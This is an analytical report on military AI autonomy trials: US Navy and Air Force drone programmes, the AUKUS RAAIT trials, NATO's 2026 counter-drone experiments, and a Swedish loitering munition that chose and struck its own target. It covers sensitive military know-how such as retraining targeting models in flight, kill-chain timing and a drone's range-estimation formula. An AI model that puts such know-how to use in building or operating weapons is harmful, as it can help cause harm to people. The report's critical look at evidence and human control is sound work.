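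The US Navy went straight to testing on uncrewed surrogates. In September 2025 it flew a BQM-177A, a jet-powered target drone, with Shield AI's software. Two of these drones flew together off California that December. Taylor (2026), in *AI-enabled autonomy demonstration conducted by U.S. Navy for Collaborative Combat Aircraft effort*, reports that they were linked to a virtual F/A-18 fighter and two simulated enemies. The test added teamwork between aircraft without risking a crewed jet, but the simulated enemies could behave only in ways their programmers had allowed.

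In September 2026 the Navy used a larger drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, to test a mission-planning link. According to Ceder (2026), operators wrote a plan for what the aircraft should do and when, sent it to the aircraft, and watched the aircraft carry it out. Following a plan is much less demanding for the AI than a dogfight, but a squadron would need this capability every day. None of the surrogates can show whether a future Navy drone could operate from a carrier deck.

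### Production before the software is ready

The US Air Force intends to use this kind of software in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. Kendall said that ACE's successes contributed to his decision to go ahead with them. Officials call the aircraft semi-autonomous, which under Directive 3000.09 would mean that a person selects the targets. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* uses the word more loosely, for aircraft that manoeuvre by themselves while taking direction from a crewed jet.

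In April 2024, the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build prototypes. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. An Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada works out how squadrons would use and maintain the aircraft. This discovery work can expose problems unrelated to how well the AI flies.

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off, but nobody was hurt. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that General Atomics traced the accident to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and that flights resumed after safety reviews and software changes. The autopilot was a new design for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Dogfights in the X-62A could not have revealed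 the fault, because the X-62A did not have that autopilot.

The Air Force awarded both companies production contracts ten weeks after the crash and four months ahead of schedule, but did not disclose their value or the number of aircraft. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) describes a separate competition for the software that will fly the missions. Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are the first to compete, in two six-month rounds, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives its users a capability they need.

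The Air Force has therefore committed to the aircraft before choosing the software that will most affect how they behave in combat. One argument for this order is that a common government design lets different companies' software run on either aircraft, so poor software can be replaced without discarding the jet. In February the Air Force said it had used this design to install software on both prototypes. But each combination of software and aircraft still needs its own tests.

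In June the Air Force expected to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026).

### Does a dogfight build trust for other missions?

Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said every lesson from the X-62A flights applied "to every task you could give to an autonomous system". The table shows how much changed between the stages.

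| Stage | Aircraft and opponents | Speed and weapons | Human role | What later stages could reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | One simulated F-16 against another | Simulated gun | Opponent in a headset | Training methods |
| X-62A, 2022–23 | One real jet against simulated enemies, then a crewed F-16 | 1,200 mph in close passes; simulated weapons | Safety pilots aboard | Safety limits and test procedures |
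| VENOM, 2026 | Standard F-16s, with several together planned | No weapons use announced | Pilot switches the AI on and off | Flight data from an ordinary fighter |
| Navy drones, December 2025 | Two real drones and a virtual fighter against two simulated enemies | Below the speed of sound; no weapons use announced | Nobody aboard | Shared software interfaces |
| CCA, from 2025 | Uncrewed jets, meant to fly with crewed fighters | Combat weapons planned | Direction from a crewed jet | Data on the aircraft that will enter service |

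Gray's claim has some support. Human pilots learn close-range manoeuvres before they move on to escorting other aircraft or attacking air defences, which is why DARPA started there, according to Pope and colleagues. A dogfight is also fast and dangerous, so software that keeps within its limits in one will probably do so on a routine patrol in the same aircraft.

But unlike a pilot, who brings general knowledge to the next mission, a neural network has learned only what its simulator and rewards contained. Even within a dogfight, Lockheed Martin's programs were sensitive to the opponent and the starting positions. Other missions are also hard for different reasons. An aircraft on an escort mission may have to decide whether a faint signal is an enemy, a decoy or an airliner, and skilful turning does not help with that decision. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*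 (2025), written by a test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, objected that the X-62A had no real sensors, jamming-type threats or uncooperative enemies, and had flown no missions beyond air combat.

ACE's managers could reply that they were testing a method. There is good evidence for that narrower claim, since engineers used the same aircraft and similar safeguards for the later work on infrared intercepts and missile evasion. The intercepts also address the objection about sensors, though one training jet is a far easier opponent than a formation that jams and hides. The ability to test new software quickly without losing an aircraft is most of what carries over, and engineers still have to measure how well the software fights in each new mission.

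Trust is also difficult to measure. DARPA put sensors in the cockpits of L-29 training jets to record pilots' physical responses as they managed the wider battle and left the dogfight to an AI. These readings can show whether a pilot is relaxed enough not to intervene, but researchers would have to compare them with how often the AI makes mistakes to judge whether that trust is justified.

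## The AUKUS trials of shared AI and autonomy

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have been trying to share AI so that one country's drone can use a program that another has trained. They do this under AUKUS, the security pact they announced in 2021. Its first pillar will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The second covers other military technology, including the Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT) project. Almost all public information about the trials comes from the three governments, which have little reason to publicise failures.

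### Upavon, April 2023

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the British defence ministry's research arm, organised the first trial, which involved more than 70 people at Upavon, an airfield in southern England. The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* describes a joint swarm of Australian, British and American equipment that detected and tracked military vehicles, though the only aircraft it names are the British Ghost and the Australian CT220. The vehicles on the ground included a Challenger 2 tank, a hired Abbot self-propelled gun and an OT-90, an infantry vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc.

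The Australian Department of Defence (2023) listed two world firsts: the teams retrained AI models in flight, and the countries used one another's models on their drones. Hugh Jeffrey, a senior Australian defence official, said the teams added new targets to the models and shared the results immediately. The event was closer to a demonstration than a test, since it involved a few vehicles on one airfield and senior officials from all three countries came to watch.

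### How to exchange and retrain a model

A detection model is a neural network that marks the objects it recognises in an image, giving each a label and a confidence score. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of numbers adjusted during training. One country shares a model by sending another a file of these weights. The receiving drone needs software that can run the network on its own processor, and it must prepare images the same way they were prepared for training. A model trained on colour photographs may fail on infrared ones. The countries also have to agree on labels. If one uses "tracked vehicle" for everything from tanks to troop carriers and another uses a separate label for each, their combined map of targets will be wrong.

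Suppose the drones encounter an OT-90, a vehicle that was not in their model's training images. They send back images, and a person draws a box around the vehicle in each one and labels it. A computer runs the model on these images, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating the process many times. Engineers normally mix in images of older targets, because a network trained only on the new vehicle tends to get worse at recognising the others. They then test the model on images not used in training and send the updated version to the drones. In their announcements, the governments did not specify whether the computing at Upavon took place on the drones or on the ground.

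A model that has changed in this way is hard to certify because the earlier tests were run on different weights. In ordinary software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects and retest only those. A neural network uses the same weights to recognize old and new targets, so training it on the OT-90 might make it mistake a friendly Warrior, a British infantry vehicle, for an OT-90.

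There is also little time to look for such mistakes while the aircraft are in the air. If the new model misidentified 2% of Warriors, a check on 50 independent images of Warriors would show no errors 36% of the time. Fifty frames from one video of one parked Warrior would be even weaker evidence. The test images would probably come from the same flight as the training images, so the model could pass the check and then fail in different light.

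Officials could certify the retraining procedure by fixing the network design and the minimum number of images in advance, and requiring every new version to pass the same locked set of tests before a drone loads it. These tests would catch many errors on familiar vehicles, but they can't include a target that nobody has photographed yet. Officials could also limit a newly retrained model to suggesting targets to a person until testers have had time to examine it. At Upavon the mission was surveillance, so a false detection would mostly have wasted an operator's time. The official accounts of the AUKUS trials don't explain how any of the three countries would approve a retrained model for use with weapons.

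### TORVICE, late 2023

The next trial, TORVICE (Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment), focused on enemy interference, which does not appear in the accounts of Upavon. In South Australia in late 2023, British and American robotic ground vehicles carried out missions such as scouting a route while Australian scientists attacked them. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2024), some of the vehicles represented uncrewed launchers for long-range weapons, but none was armed.

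The scientists used electronic warfare, lasers and interference with navigation signals. Each attack tests a different part of a vehicle. Jamming can cut the link to the operator, so the vehicle must stop, turn back or carry on without commands. A laser can blind the camera used to detect obstacles. False navigation signals can be worse than none, because the vehicle may follow them to the wrong place unless it checks its position in another way, for example by counting wheel turns.

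The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* states that the vehicles conducted "a large number of missions" under attack and that the aim was to find and fix weaknesses. The attackers knew the equipment, which suited them to that task, but they were scientists producing chosen effects, not an opposing force trying to win. Even a full set of results would therefore not have shown how often the vehicles would fail in war. TORVICE also used different machines from those at Upavon, and it did not show whether a team could still retrain a drone's model while an enemy jammed the link that carries images out and the new model back.

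### From detection to decision, 2024–25

The 2024 trial was part of Project Convergence, a large US-led experiment. Several drones from each country flew in the same airspace while a joint team retrained the drones' AI and loaded it onto them, according to the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) reported that the team also linked algorithms in sequence to support target detection and decision-making. The strikes were simulated, and the British account describes a human operator using the drones to locate and destroy targets.

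Linking algorithms saves time but lets errors build up. If three steps are each correct 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is correct only 73% of the time. The operator at the end can reject a false target but will never see a vehicle that the first step missed.

Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon's director for trusted AI and autonomy, said an advantage of the joint work was that the partners no longer trained their systems only on US operational data. Training images are scarce, so this is probably the best technical argument for sharing.

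In July 2025, the partners put RAAIT on air, land and sea vehicles during Talisman Sabre, an exercise in Australia. Under the direction of a military headquarters, they used it to detect and delay a landing from the sea at Shoalwater Bay, again with simulated strikes, according to the Australian Department of Defence.

### The Army Warfighting Experiment, March 2026

By March 2026, soldiers were doing more of the work themselves. Australian, British and American troops spent three weeks on Salisbury Plain, a British training area, using drones to search woodland. They launched up to six at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises. An operator assigned an area, and the drones divided it among themselves, scanned it and sent back images. Lance Corporal Kai Smith, an Australian drone operator, called the system "pretty simple AI software" in an account by the Australian Department of Defence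 (2026).

As the drones found possible targets, people confirmed or corrected the results, and the team used this feedback to improve the models. The experiment ended with assessed missions. Almost continuous rain made the conditions harder and the trial more useful. But if the team assessed the models in the same woods where it had refined them, the scores would overstate how well the models would perform in other woods.

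Going from two drones to six also makes false alarms a bigger problem. If each drone checks two images per second and raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, two drones produce about 14 false alarms an hour and six produce about 43. The operator has to dismiss all of them without missing a real target.

The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) presents data-sharing as the trial's main achievement. A British swarm sent what it found to a British server, which passed it to American and Australian servers. The countries also worked on agreeing in advance what a swarm may do, which they cannot settle with a technical standard. They flew only in the third week, and they took turns. The trial therefore tested the connection between their computers more than it tested three swarms working together in the air. The organisers plan to add virtual drones to the real ones in 2027, to reach the numbers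 an army might use in combat.

### Maritime Big Play

The same three countries run a parallel series at sea called Maritime Big Play. It began in September 2024, when naval personnel in Portugal controlled uncrewed vessels in Australia, more than 10,000 miles away, according to the Royal Navy (2024). The following month, operators in the United States controlled vehicles near Jervis Bay, on Australia's east coast, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled vehicles off the US coast.

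In July 2025, Australian operators at Jervis Bay handed control of a large British underwater vehicle, which was in the UK at the time, back to a British team, the Australian Department of Defence (2025) reported. If the commands went through a satellite in geostationary orbit, each would take at least a quarter of a second to arrive, which is awkward for steering around an obstacle but unimportant for sending a route. Making sure that exactly one station is in charge is harder than dealing with the distance. If operators at both stations think they have control, they may send conflicting orders, and if neither station has control, the vehicle needs a safe default, such as holding its position. Each command must also mean the same thing at both stations.

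The October 2024 event at Jervis Bay was the first large one, with 30 systems. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II in action at Exercise Autonomous Warrior 2024* (2024) lists two large Australian underwater vehicles, Ghost Shark and Speartooth, among them. The United States brought a communications network called MUSIC and its Common Control System, software that can operate several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. US Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Partners Complete Successful Tests of Autonomous and Networked Systems* (2024) describes a plan to combine the best parts of the three countries' control systems into one.

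DefenseScoop's *U.S. flaunts diverse drones, high-altitude balloons and more at AUKUS event* (2024) cites a senior US defence official as saying that some of the uncrewed vessels were already at sea, but that the partners had not yet decided to buy or speed up any system as a result of the event. In practice, the event was a discovery experiment and a showcase rather than a gate for acquisition decisions.

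Japan observed the trials in 2024 and took part for the first time on 16 and 17 July 2025. At Jervis Bay, it joined tests of underwater acoustic messaging, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Japan’s participation in an experimental exercise on maritime autonomous systems* (2025). The partners also used acoustic messages to assign tasks to an underwater vehicle at sea.

Radio waves fade within a short distance in seawater, so submerged vehicles communicate by sound. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so a message takes nearly seven seconds to cover ten kilometres. Acoustic links also carry very little data. At 1,000 bits per second, a modest detection model of ten megabytes would take 22 hours to send. Operators can tell a submerged vehicle to search a new area, but they cannot realistically replace its model as the teams did with the aircraft at Upavon.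 The vehicle would have to surface first or keep using the model loaded before the mission.

In summer 2025 the partners and Japan also launched an uncrewed aircraft by remote command from thousands of kilometres away, and it collected targeting data. An event in late 2025 brought more than 200 people and about 30 technologies to Australia's east coast. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reported that an OWL-B, an Australian drone that destroys itself when it attacks, hit a target at long range, but did not mention how many attempts this took. Companies adjusted their equipment during the event, which is a good way to find and fix faults but makes it harder to tell which version produced a result.

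For 2026, the partners planned common control software, a shared baseline for autonomy, and a test environment for simulating real operations, according to the Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year’s successes* (2026). The test environment could improve the evidence most, because all three countries could run the same scenarios on every new version of a program.

The latest event ran from 5 to 25 October 2026 off Southern California and involved more than 40 technologies and some live firing. The US Navy did not identify the technologies or disclose how many vessels took part, according to The Vanguard USA's *AUKUS partners test 40-plus autonomous, crewed systems*. But Britain disclosed that it contributed 13 surface vessels, four underwater gliders and two practice targets. Captain Keith Taylor of the Royal Navy described the common control software as still in development.

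As the event closed, Britain announced that it would lead development of three payloads for underwater vehicles, including a sonar and a sensor for finding submarines. All three countries should be able to use the payloads from 2027. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats* links the announcement to the exercise, but ministers had launched the wider project in May, so the October results can't have prompted it.

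### The British drone swarm

The joint work has fed into a national programme, the Software Defined Swarms demonstrator, which Dstl says builds on AUKUS activity. One of the project's two competing designs comes from BlueBear, whose Ghost drones flew at Upavon. A group led by the software company Applied Intuition produced the other after winning a contract in February 2026.

Applied Intuition's group showed eight quadcopters to journalists in Wales on 28 April. Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) reports that engineers can run thousands of simulated tests, faster than real time, to remove basic faults before live flights. The aim is for one person to supervise many drones, but safety rules for the day required a pilot for each one, so the demonstration could not show how the swarm would perform without individual pilots. The scenario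 also included a larger type of drone, which did not fly.

The first phase ended that month. A minister told Parliament that the Army had since "fielded" the resulting test bed to support experiments, according to Forces News' *Army completes first phase of land drone swarm project*. This is a looser sense of "fielded" than issuing equipment for real operations. Dstl reported that by September, soldiers had experimented with a swarm of eight drones for eight weeks, and that the Army planned more trials through 2027 to guide what it buys.

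Eight weeks with ordinary users can reveal a lot about controls, training and which tasks suit a swarm, but less about reliability. If the soldiers had flown one swarm mission every working day, they would have completed 40. Even if all 40 had gone without a failure and the software had never changed, they would rule out only failure rates above about 7%. The eight drones in a swarm do not fail independently, so the missions cannot be counted as 320 separate trials.

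### What the governments published

The published figures mostly describe the size of the trials.

| Trial | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Upavon, 2023 | More than 70 people; types of vehicle | Detection and false-alarm rates; time needed to retrain |
| TORVICE, 2023 | Types of attack | Share of missions completed under each attack |
| Project Convergence, 2024 | Drones from all three countries; simulated strikes | Accuracy of the chain; time saved |
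| Army Warfighting Experiment, 2026 | Up to six drones; one week of flying | Scores from the assessed missions |
| Maritime Big Play, 2024–26 | Control from over 10,000 miles; about 30 technologies, later over 40 | Lost links; failed handovers; hits per attempt |
| British swarm, 2026 | Eight drones; eight weeks | Number of flights; tasks completed; pilot interventions |

There is good reason to keep some of these results secret, because a published list of the attacks that stopped a robotic vehicle would help an enemy. The case for secrecy is weaker for a false-alarm rate measured on a British training area. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the models improved between 2023 and 2026.

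### The promise for 2024

In December 2023 the three defence ministers said they aimed to integrate RAAIT into national programmes in 2024. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Defense Ministers Meeting Joint Statement* (2023) gives the purpose as rapid adoption on land and at sea. By August 2024 the British government was saying that the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven", and it gave no date. None of the governments' later accounts of the trials reports that any country met the 2024 target.

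The clearest sign of adoption came about two years later, when Dstl used RAAIT technology to build ANVIL, which lets soldiers train drones to recognise new targets within 24 hours. The UK government's *Developing drone technology for future warfare* reports that the equipment is going to three Army units to familiarise them with computer vision. Training a model this way is much slower than retraining it in flight, but it leaves time for someone to check the result.

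Another project under the same pact reached military aircraft sooner. British algorithms had processed data aboard US maritime patrol aircraft by December 2023, according to the UK government's *Dstl AI success with AUKUS* (2023). The partners first used jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft in July 2025. The algorithms help crews find submarines in data from floating sensors. They are probably easier to approve because they are decision-support systems and do not need retraining during a flight.

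On the public evidence, the partners missed their target, although Britain has since given soldiers a version of the technology as experimental equipment. Much of the work is classified, and the ministers' wording was loose enough that a research project begun in 2024 might count as integration.

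## NATO's counter-drone experiments of 2026

NATO spent 2026 trying to connect its 32 members' defences against drones, much as AUKUS had to connect the equipment of three countries. It set up the Layered Counter-UAS Initiative (LCI-X; UAS stands for uncrewed aircraft system) in September 2025, according to Shephard Media's *NATO FUSE exercise plays out real-world scenario*. Drones had entered Polish airspace that month. Major General Arnoud Stallmann is a senior officer at Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that runs LCI-X. In IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting*, he said the incursions had made the work more urgent, and that NATO needed something cheaper than fighter aircraft and large missiles to stop small drones.

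A layered defence gives several kinds of equipment a chance to stop each drone. Suppose jammers stop 60 of 100 attacking drones and interceptors hit 80% of the rest, so that eight get through. If the enemy switches to drones that need neither a radio link nor satellite navigation, the jammers may stop none, and 20 get through.

### A campaign built from cells

LCI-X tests cells, each of which is a group of sensors, command software and weapons that protects one area. Radars, microphones and radio detectors find a drone, the software combines their reports, and a jammer or an interceptor stops it. The organisers planned a series of events called Crucibles, each harder than the last. They began with one cell, then linked several, then joined them to NATO's command networks.

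NATO Allied Command Transformation describes three-month cycles in which the organisers look for new equipment, test it and connect it to the other equipment, but the four events of 2026 came about two months apart. This pace suits a threat that changes quickly, but it makes progress hard to measure. If cells stopped fewer drones in August than in April, the equipment might have become worse or the test might have become harder. Running one unchanged scenario at every event would help the organisers tell which had happened.

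The organisers of LCI-X also promised an "unscripted" adversary that would force the defenders to adapt, according to JATEC's *Lighting the Path Forward* (2025). JATEC is a joint NATO-Ukrainian centre in Poland that passes on lessons from the war in Ukraine.

### Romania, April

The first Crucible tested whether equipment from many makers could work as a single cell. About 500 people from 21 countries, half of them from industry, brought about 215 systems to the Capu Midia range on the Black Sea, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Experimentation to Capability* (2026). Participants faced target drones that imitated Russian equipment and tactics and sometimes flew over the sea in swarm-like patterns. Ukrainian experts advised on how the drones should behave.

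Participants could see how well the cell detected, tracked, disrupted and brought down the targets. The command mentions successful interceptions but gives no success rates. It describes the event as a baseline for later ones, but without figures outsiders cannot make that comparison.

Testing a whole cell at once shows whether it works, but shows little about which parts matter. When a cell with several radars and jammers stops a drone, half of the equipment may have contributed nothing. To find out what a cell's microphones add, testers must repeat the same attack with the microphones switched off. Ten devices that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, so a short event can try only a few.

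### Finland and Latvia, June

In early June, the organisers moved on to several cells in different places. When a drone passes from one cell's area into another's, the second cell has to recognise it as the same drone. Otherwise both cells may fire at it, or each may leave it to the other. NATO's call for participants set out a plan to connect a Finnish site to one in Latvia through a laboratory in Riihimäki, and to let an air-surveillance centre see the cells' data. To take part, companies needed technology at readiness level 6 or above, roughly a prototype that has worked in a relevant environment.

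The test site in Finland was exposed to real jamming and spoofing (the sending of false navigation signals). Captain Joe Pisoni, the US Navy officer who directs LCI-X, said in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Advances Counter-UAS Integration Through LCI-X Crucible 2-26 in Finland* (2026) that the team treated this interference as part of the experiment. It was more realistic than anything a friendly team would have staged, and it supplied the jamming that many trials lack. But the testers could not turn it off or repeat it at the same strength for every company, so a system that failed may have faced stronger jamming than one that succeeded.

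The command called the companies' growing willingness to work together one of the most encouraging outcomes. This willingness matters for interoperability, but it is not evidence of how many drones the cells would stop.

Ruitenberg's (2026) press report from Latvia, *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses mark Europe’s counter-drone*, was less favorable, describing mixed results for interceptors at about the same time. One officer said drone technology was "a couple of steps ahead" of the means to counter it, and that interceptors have to work every time to prevent losses. Even an interceptor that hits 95% of its targets will miss at least one drone in a group of 20 about 64% of the time.

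### How SAPIENT connects unlike equipment

Radars, cameras and jammers from different makers usually produce data in different formats. SAPIENT (Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology), a data standard developed by Britain's Dstl, gives them a common format. Each device first registers with the command software and lists what it can detect and which orders it accepts. It then reports every detection in a set form that includes the object's location, the time, the object's probable identity and a confidence level. Orders to the devices use the same standard.

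Connecting each of 70 systems directly to every other would take 2,415 links. With a shared standard such as SAPIENT, each system needs only one translator, or 70 in all. Engineers had linked more than 70 systems in earlier NATO trials, and some worked as soon as they were plugged in, according to Eurasia Review's *NATO Exercise Highlights Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems*. SAPIENT is still going through NATO's years-long process for becoming an alliance-wide standard.

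The table follows one drone from radar detection to interception, using invented times. The drone flies straight towards the cell at 50 metres per second, roughly the speed of a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia uses against Ukraine. The interceptor flies at 80 metres per second.

| Time | Distance of drone | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 km | The radar reports an unknown object, its position and speed, and a 60% chance that it is a drone |
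| 5 s | 9.75 km | The command software orders a camera to look at that position |
| 20 s | 9 km | The camera reports an attack drone, with 95% confidence |
| 25 s | 8.75 km | The software merges the reports into one track and suggests an interceptor |
| 80 s | 6 km | The operator approves, and the software sends the track to the interceptor |
| 126 s | 3.7 km | The interceptor reaches the drone, and the sensors check whether it is falling |

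A message can follow the standard and still be wrong. If the camera's clock is two seconds off, it will place the drone 100 metres from where the radar does, and the software may show two drones. Confidence scores also need checking, because two makers' cameras may both report 90% confidence when one is right nine times in ten and the other only seven.

### Baltic Trust, August

Baltic Trust ran in Latvia from 3 to 14 August and included the third Crucible. The aim was to test whether many cells, spread among different units, could share one picture of the airspace and coordinate their responses as drones moved between them, according to a NATO briefing quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian, NATO troops collaborate on C-UAS battlefield tactics in Exercise Baltic Trust* (2026). The exercise was also meant to train soldiers. NATO's *Baltic Trust (BATT26)* (2026) explains that existing courses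 rarely combined live drones and counter-drone equipment with field exercises and command decisions.

In May, about 300 people tested more than 60 commercial systems and 40 command applications in a controlled setting in the Netherlands. Unmanned Airspace's *NATO tests C-UAS tech and concepts ahead of Baltic Trust exercise* (2026) reports that only technologies that proved interoperable there could go on to Latvia. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which organised the May event, says the best performers advanced. Testing them again in August was good practice, because the top scores in a first test usually overstate how well those systems perform.

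NCIA (2026) named three of its measures for Baltic Trust: detection speed, tracking continuity and data accuracy. Continuity matters because software that loses a drone for a few seconds may label it as a new one when it reappears, and an operator may then send a second interceptor after a drone that the first is about to hit. The agency did not publish scores or mention false alarms, which can increase when a system reports faster.

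The opposing crews flew Shahed-type and other targets, and Ukrainian experts adjusted the flight settings to match current practice at the front. *JATEC's Ukrainian experts advise NATO on countering drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that these experts also made sure the crews kept strictly to their flight plans. This seems inconsistent with the "unscripted" adversary that JATEC had described the previous November. Fixed plans keep aircraft apart and let testers give each cell the same attack. But the August flights were not a true force-on-force exercise, because a crew that must follow its plan can't exploit a gap it notices in the defence.

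One company that did report a result, the British firm Enterprise Control Systems, raised a sensor mast more than 30 metres to see over the pine forest. Its software also had to merge its own data with data from six other companies' sensors, and the firm says it succeeded, according to Kurir's *NATO ISPROBAO SPECIJALNO BRITANSKO ORUŽJE Saveznici iznenadili Ruse na istoku Evrope*. The need for a mast is a useful finding, because a cell that worked on the open coast of the Black Sea might detect very little from the floor of a Latvian forest.

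Sources differ on the exercise's size. Euromaidan Press' *650 participants from 24 countries* (2026) attributes the figures in its title to Ukraine's General Staff. Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 1,000 participants, with military personnel from 25 NATO countries and Ukraine. The two sources probably counted different groups, since the ministry's figure is for the Crucible, which was only part of Baltic Trust.

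On the last day, a NATO fighter shot down a real drone over Latvia after Russian jamming had pushed it off course, Euromaidan Press reported. LCI-X is supposed to make such expensive responses unnecessary, though nothing suggests that the experimental cells had a chance to stop this drone and failed.

### FUSE, October

The fourth Crucible took place in the second half of October at two Latvian bases, Ādaži and Sēlija, alongside two other experiments. NATO showed all three to senior visitors on 29 and 30 October under the name FUSE (Federated Unified Sensing and Effects). Stallmann put attendance at more than 30 countries and 100 companies. UA.News' *NATO begins testing new defense technologies in Latvia* (2026), published as the trials began, reports nearly 100 companies from more than 20 countries. The UA.News country count covers the companies' home countries, which may explain the difference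 in countries.

The second experiment, Digital Backbone Experimentation (DiBaX), tests the networks that carry the data. It has taken place in Latvia every year since 2022, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *NATO's DiBaX to return to Latvia for 5th anniversary* (2026), and uses the country's military 5G test network. In 2026, the teams tried to combine military and civilian networks and to keep communications going when part of a network failed. The third experiment, Next Generation Targeting, uses AI to combine data from different countries and suggest targets, including some far behind the front.

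The scenario included a drone swarm, and participants tested whether they could intercept a drone flying from Lithuania into Latvia. Intercepting a drone across a border is legally as well as technically difficult, because each country has its own rules on who may fire. The Latvian news site bb.lv reported that developers used AI to translate between incompatible data standards, sometimes within hours. This could save months of work, but translations produced this quickly need careful checking. For example, if one system reports height above sea level and the translator treats it as height above the ground, every message will still look valid, but an interceptor over terrain 100 metres above sea level will fly 100 metres too high.

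NATO has not published interception rates for the event. Such a rate would need a careful definition, partly because a drone can glide a long way after an interceptor hits it. *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) includes a photograph of a Shahed-type target doing this. If a drone glides five metres forward for each metre it falls, one hit at a height of 500 metres will land 2.5 kilometres farther on, perhaps with its warhead intact. A cell defending a power station would therefore have to hit this drone at least 2.5 kilometres away.

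NATO wants Next Generation Targeting to cut the time from information to decision by more than half, IBTimes UK reported. The aim applies to targeting in general, but the drone example in the table shows what such a cut could achieve. In that example, the cell decided after 80 seconds and its interceptor met the drone 3.7 kilometres away. If that interceptor missed and the cell immediately launched another, the second would meet the drone at 2.3 kilometres, which is too close. Deciding after 40 seconds would allow attempts at 4.9 and 3.0 kilometres. If each attempt independently has a 70% chance of success, the chance of stopping the drone in time would rise from 70% to 91%.

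NATO says people will keep authority over the use of force and the AI will only support their decisions. How much this protects human control depends on how much of the time saved is taken from the person deciding. In the table, the sensors and software took 25 seconds and the operator took 55. Cutting that 80-second total by more than half would leave the operator less than 40 seconds, even if the machines needed no time. For a strike on a distant headquarters, where staff may spend hours gathering and comparing reports, software could save most of the time without hurrying the person who decides. NATO could make its promise easier to judge by reporting decision time separately from the rest.

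### The Swedish drone that chose its target

People had a much smaller role in a weapon test reported in September 2026. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that selected and bombed a target by itself, using a map on which people had drawn limits. The flight took place months earlier, at an event that the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors called Winter Demo 2026.

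The drone was a cheap loitering munition, a weapon that searches an area before it attacks, and ran software from the Swedish start-up Scaleout Systems. After someone pressed a button to start the mission, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, located several possible targets and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive, completing the mission in under 320 seconds without needing a radio link, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. A pilot stood by to take over. People had set the mission's limits, but the drone picked the individual target, so it was an autonomous weapon system in the usual sense.

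NATO played a small part in this demonstration. Its start-up programme, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), gave a Scaleout project 100,000 euros, training and access to test sites. The demonstration was part of BAE Systems Bofors's own munition programme, and NATO had not ordered the drone. Calling the software company "NATO-backed" is therefore fair, but applying the term to the weapon is misleading. The test was not part of LCI-X or Next Generation Targeting, and it is not evidence of whether NATO would let a machine choose targets.

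Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how similar software worked in what appears to have been a separate demonstration. The drone had no sensor for measuring distance, so it estimated the distance to a vehicle from the vehicle's apparent size:

distance = f × W / w

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, W is the vehicle's real width and w is its width in the image, also in pixels. If f is 1,000 and a vehicle seven metres long fills 35 pixels, it is 200 metres away. The formula works only if the software has recognised the vehicle correctly. If the object is really a five-metre van, it is only 143 metres away, and a mistake about what the target is has also become a mistake about where it is. By averaging many images, Scaleout says, the drone located its targets to within one or two metres.

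The software scored each detected vehicle and pursued the one with the highest score. When it lost track of the target, it flew to the last known position and searched again. Scaleout tested it at −18°C and acknowledged that heavy fog made detection difficult. The company describes the conditions as arctic, but the test site at Karlskoga is at about the same latitude as Stockholm.

These flights proved that a small, cheap computer can run the whole sequence from search to attack, but they are very weak evidence of reliability. One success rules out only failure rates above 95%, and the accounts describe no test with civilian vehicles among the military ones.

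### From the range to the border

NATO has tried to get technologies into use sooner after trials like these. Under the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which its members approved in June 2025, testers should finish checking a promising technology within a year of identifying it. The Atlantic Council's *Innovation ranges* describes five pilot sites where companies can test equipment with soldiers before governments decide whether to buy it. One is at Sēlija, where companies tested interceptor drones and jammers in March 2026. Finland has hosted events on communications and AI. A permanent site should make results easier to compare, because testers can keep the same instruments and repeat the same scenarios. A year is enough for several rounds of testing, but may not be enough to test equipment in every season at every place where it has to work.

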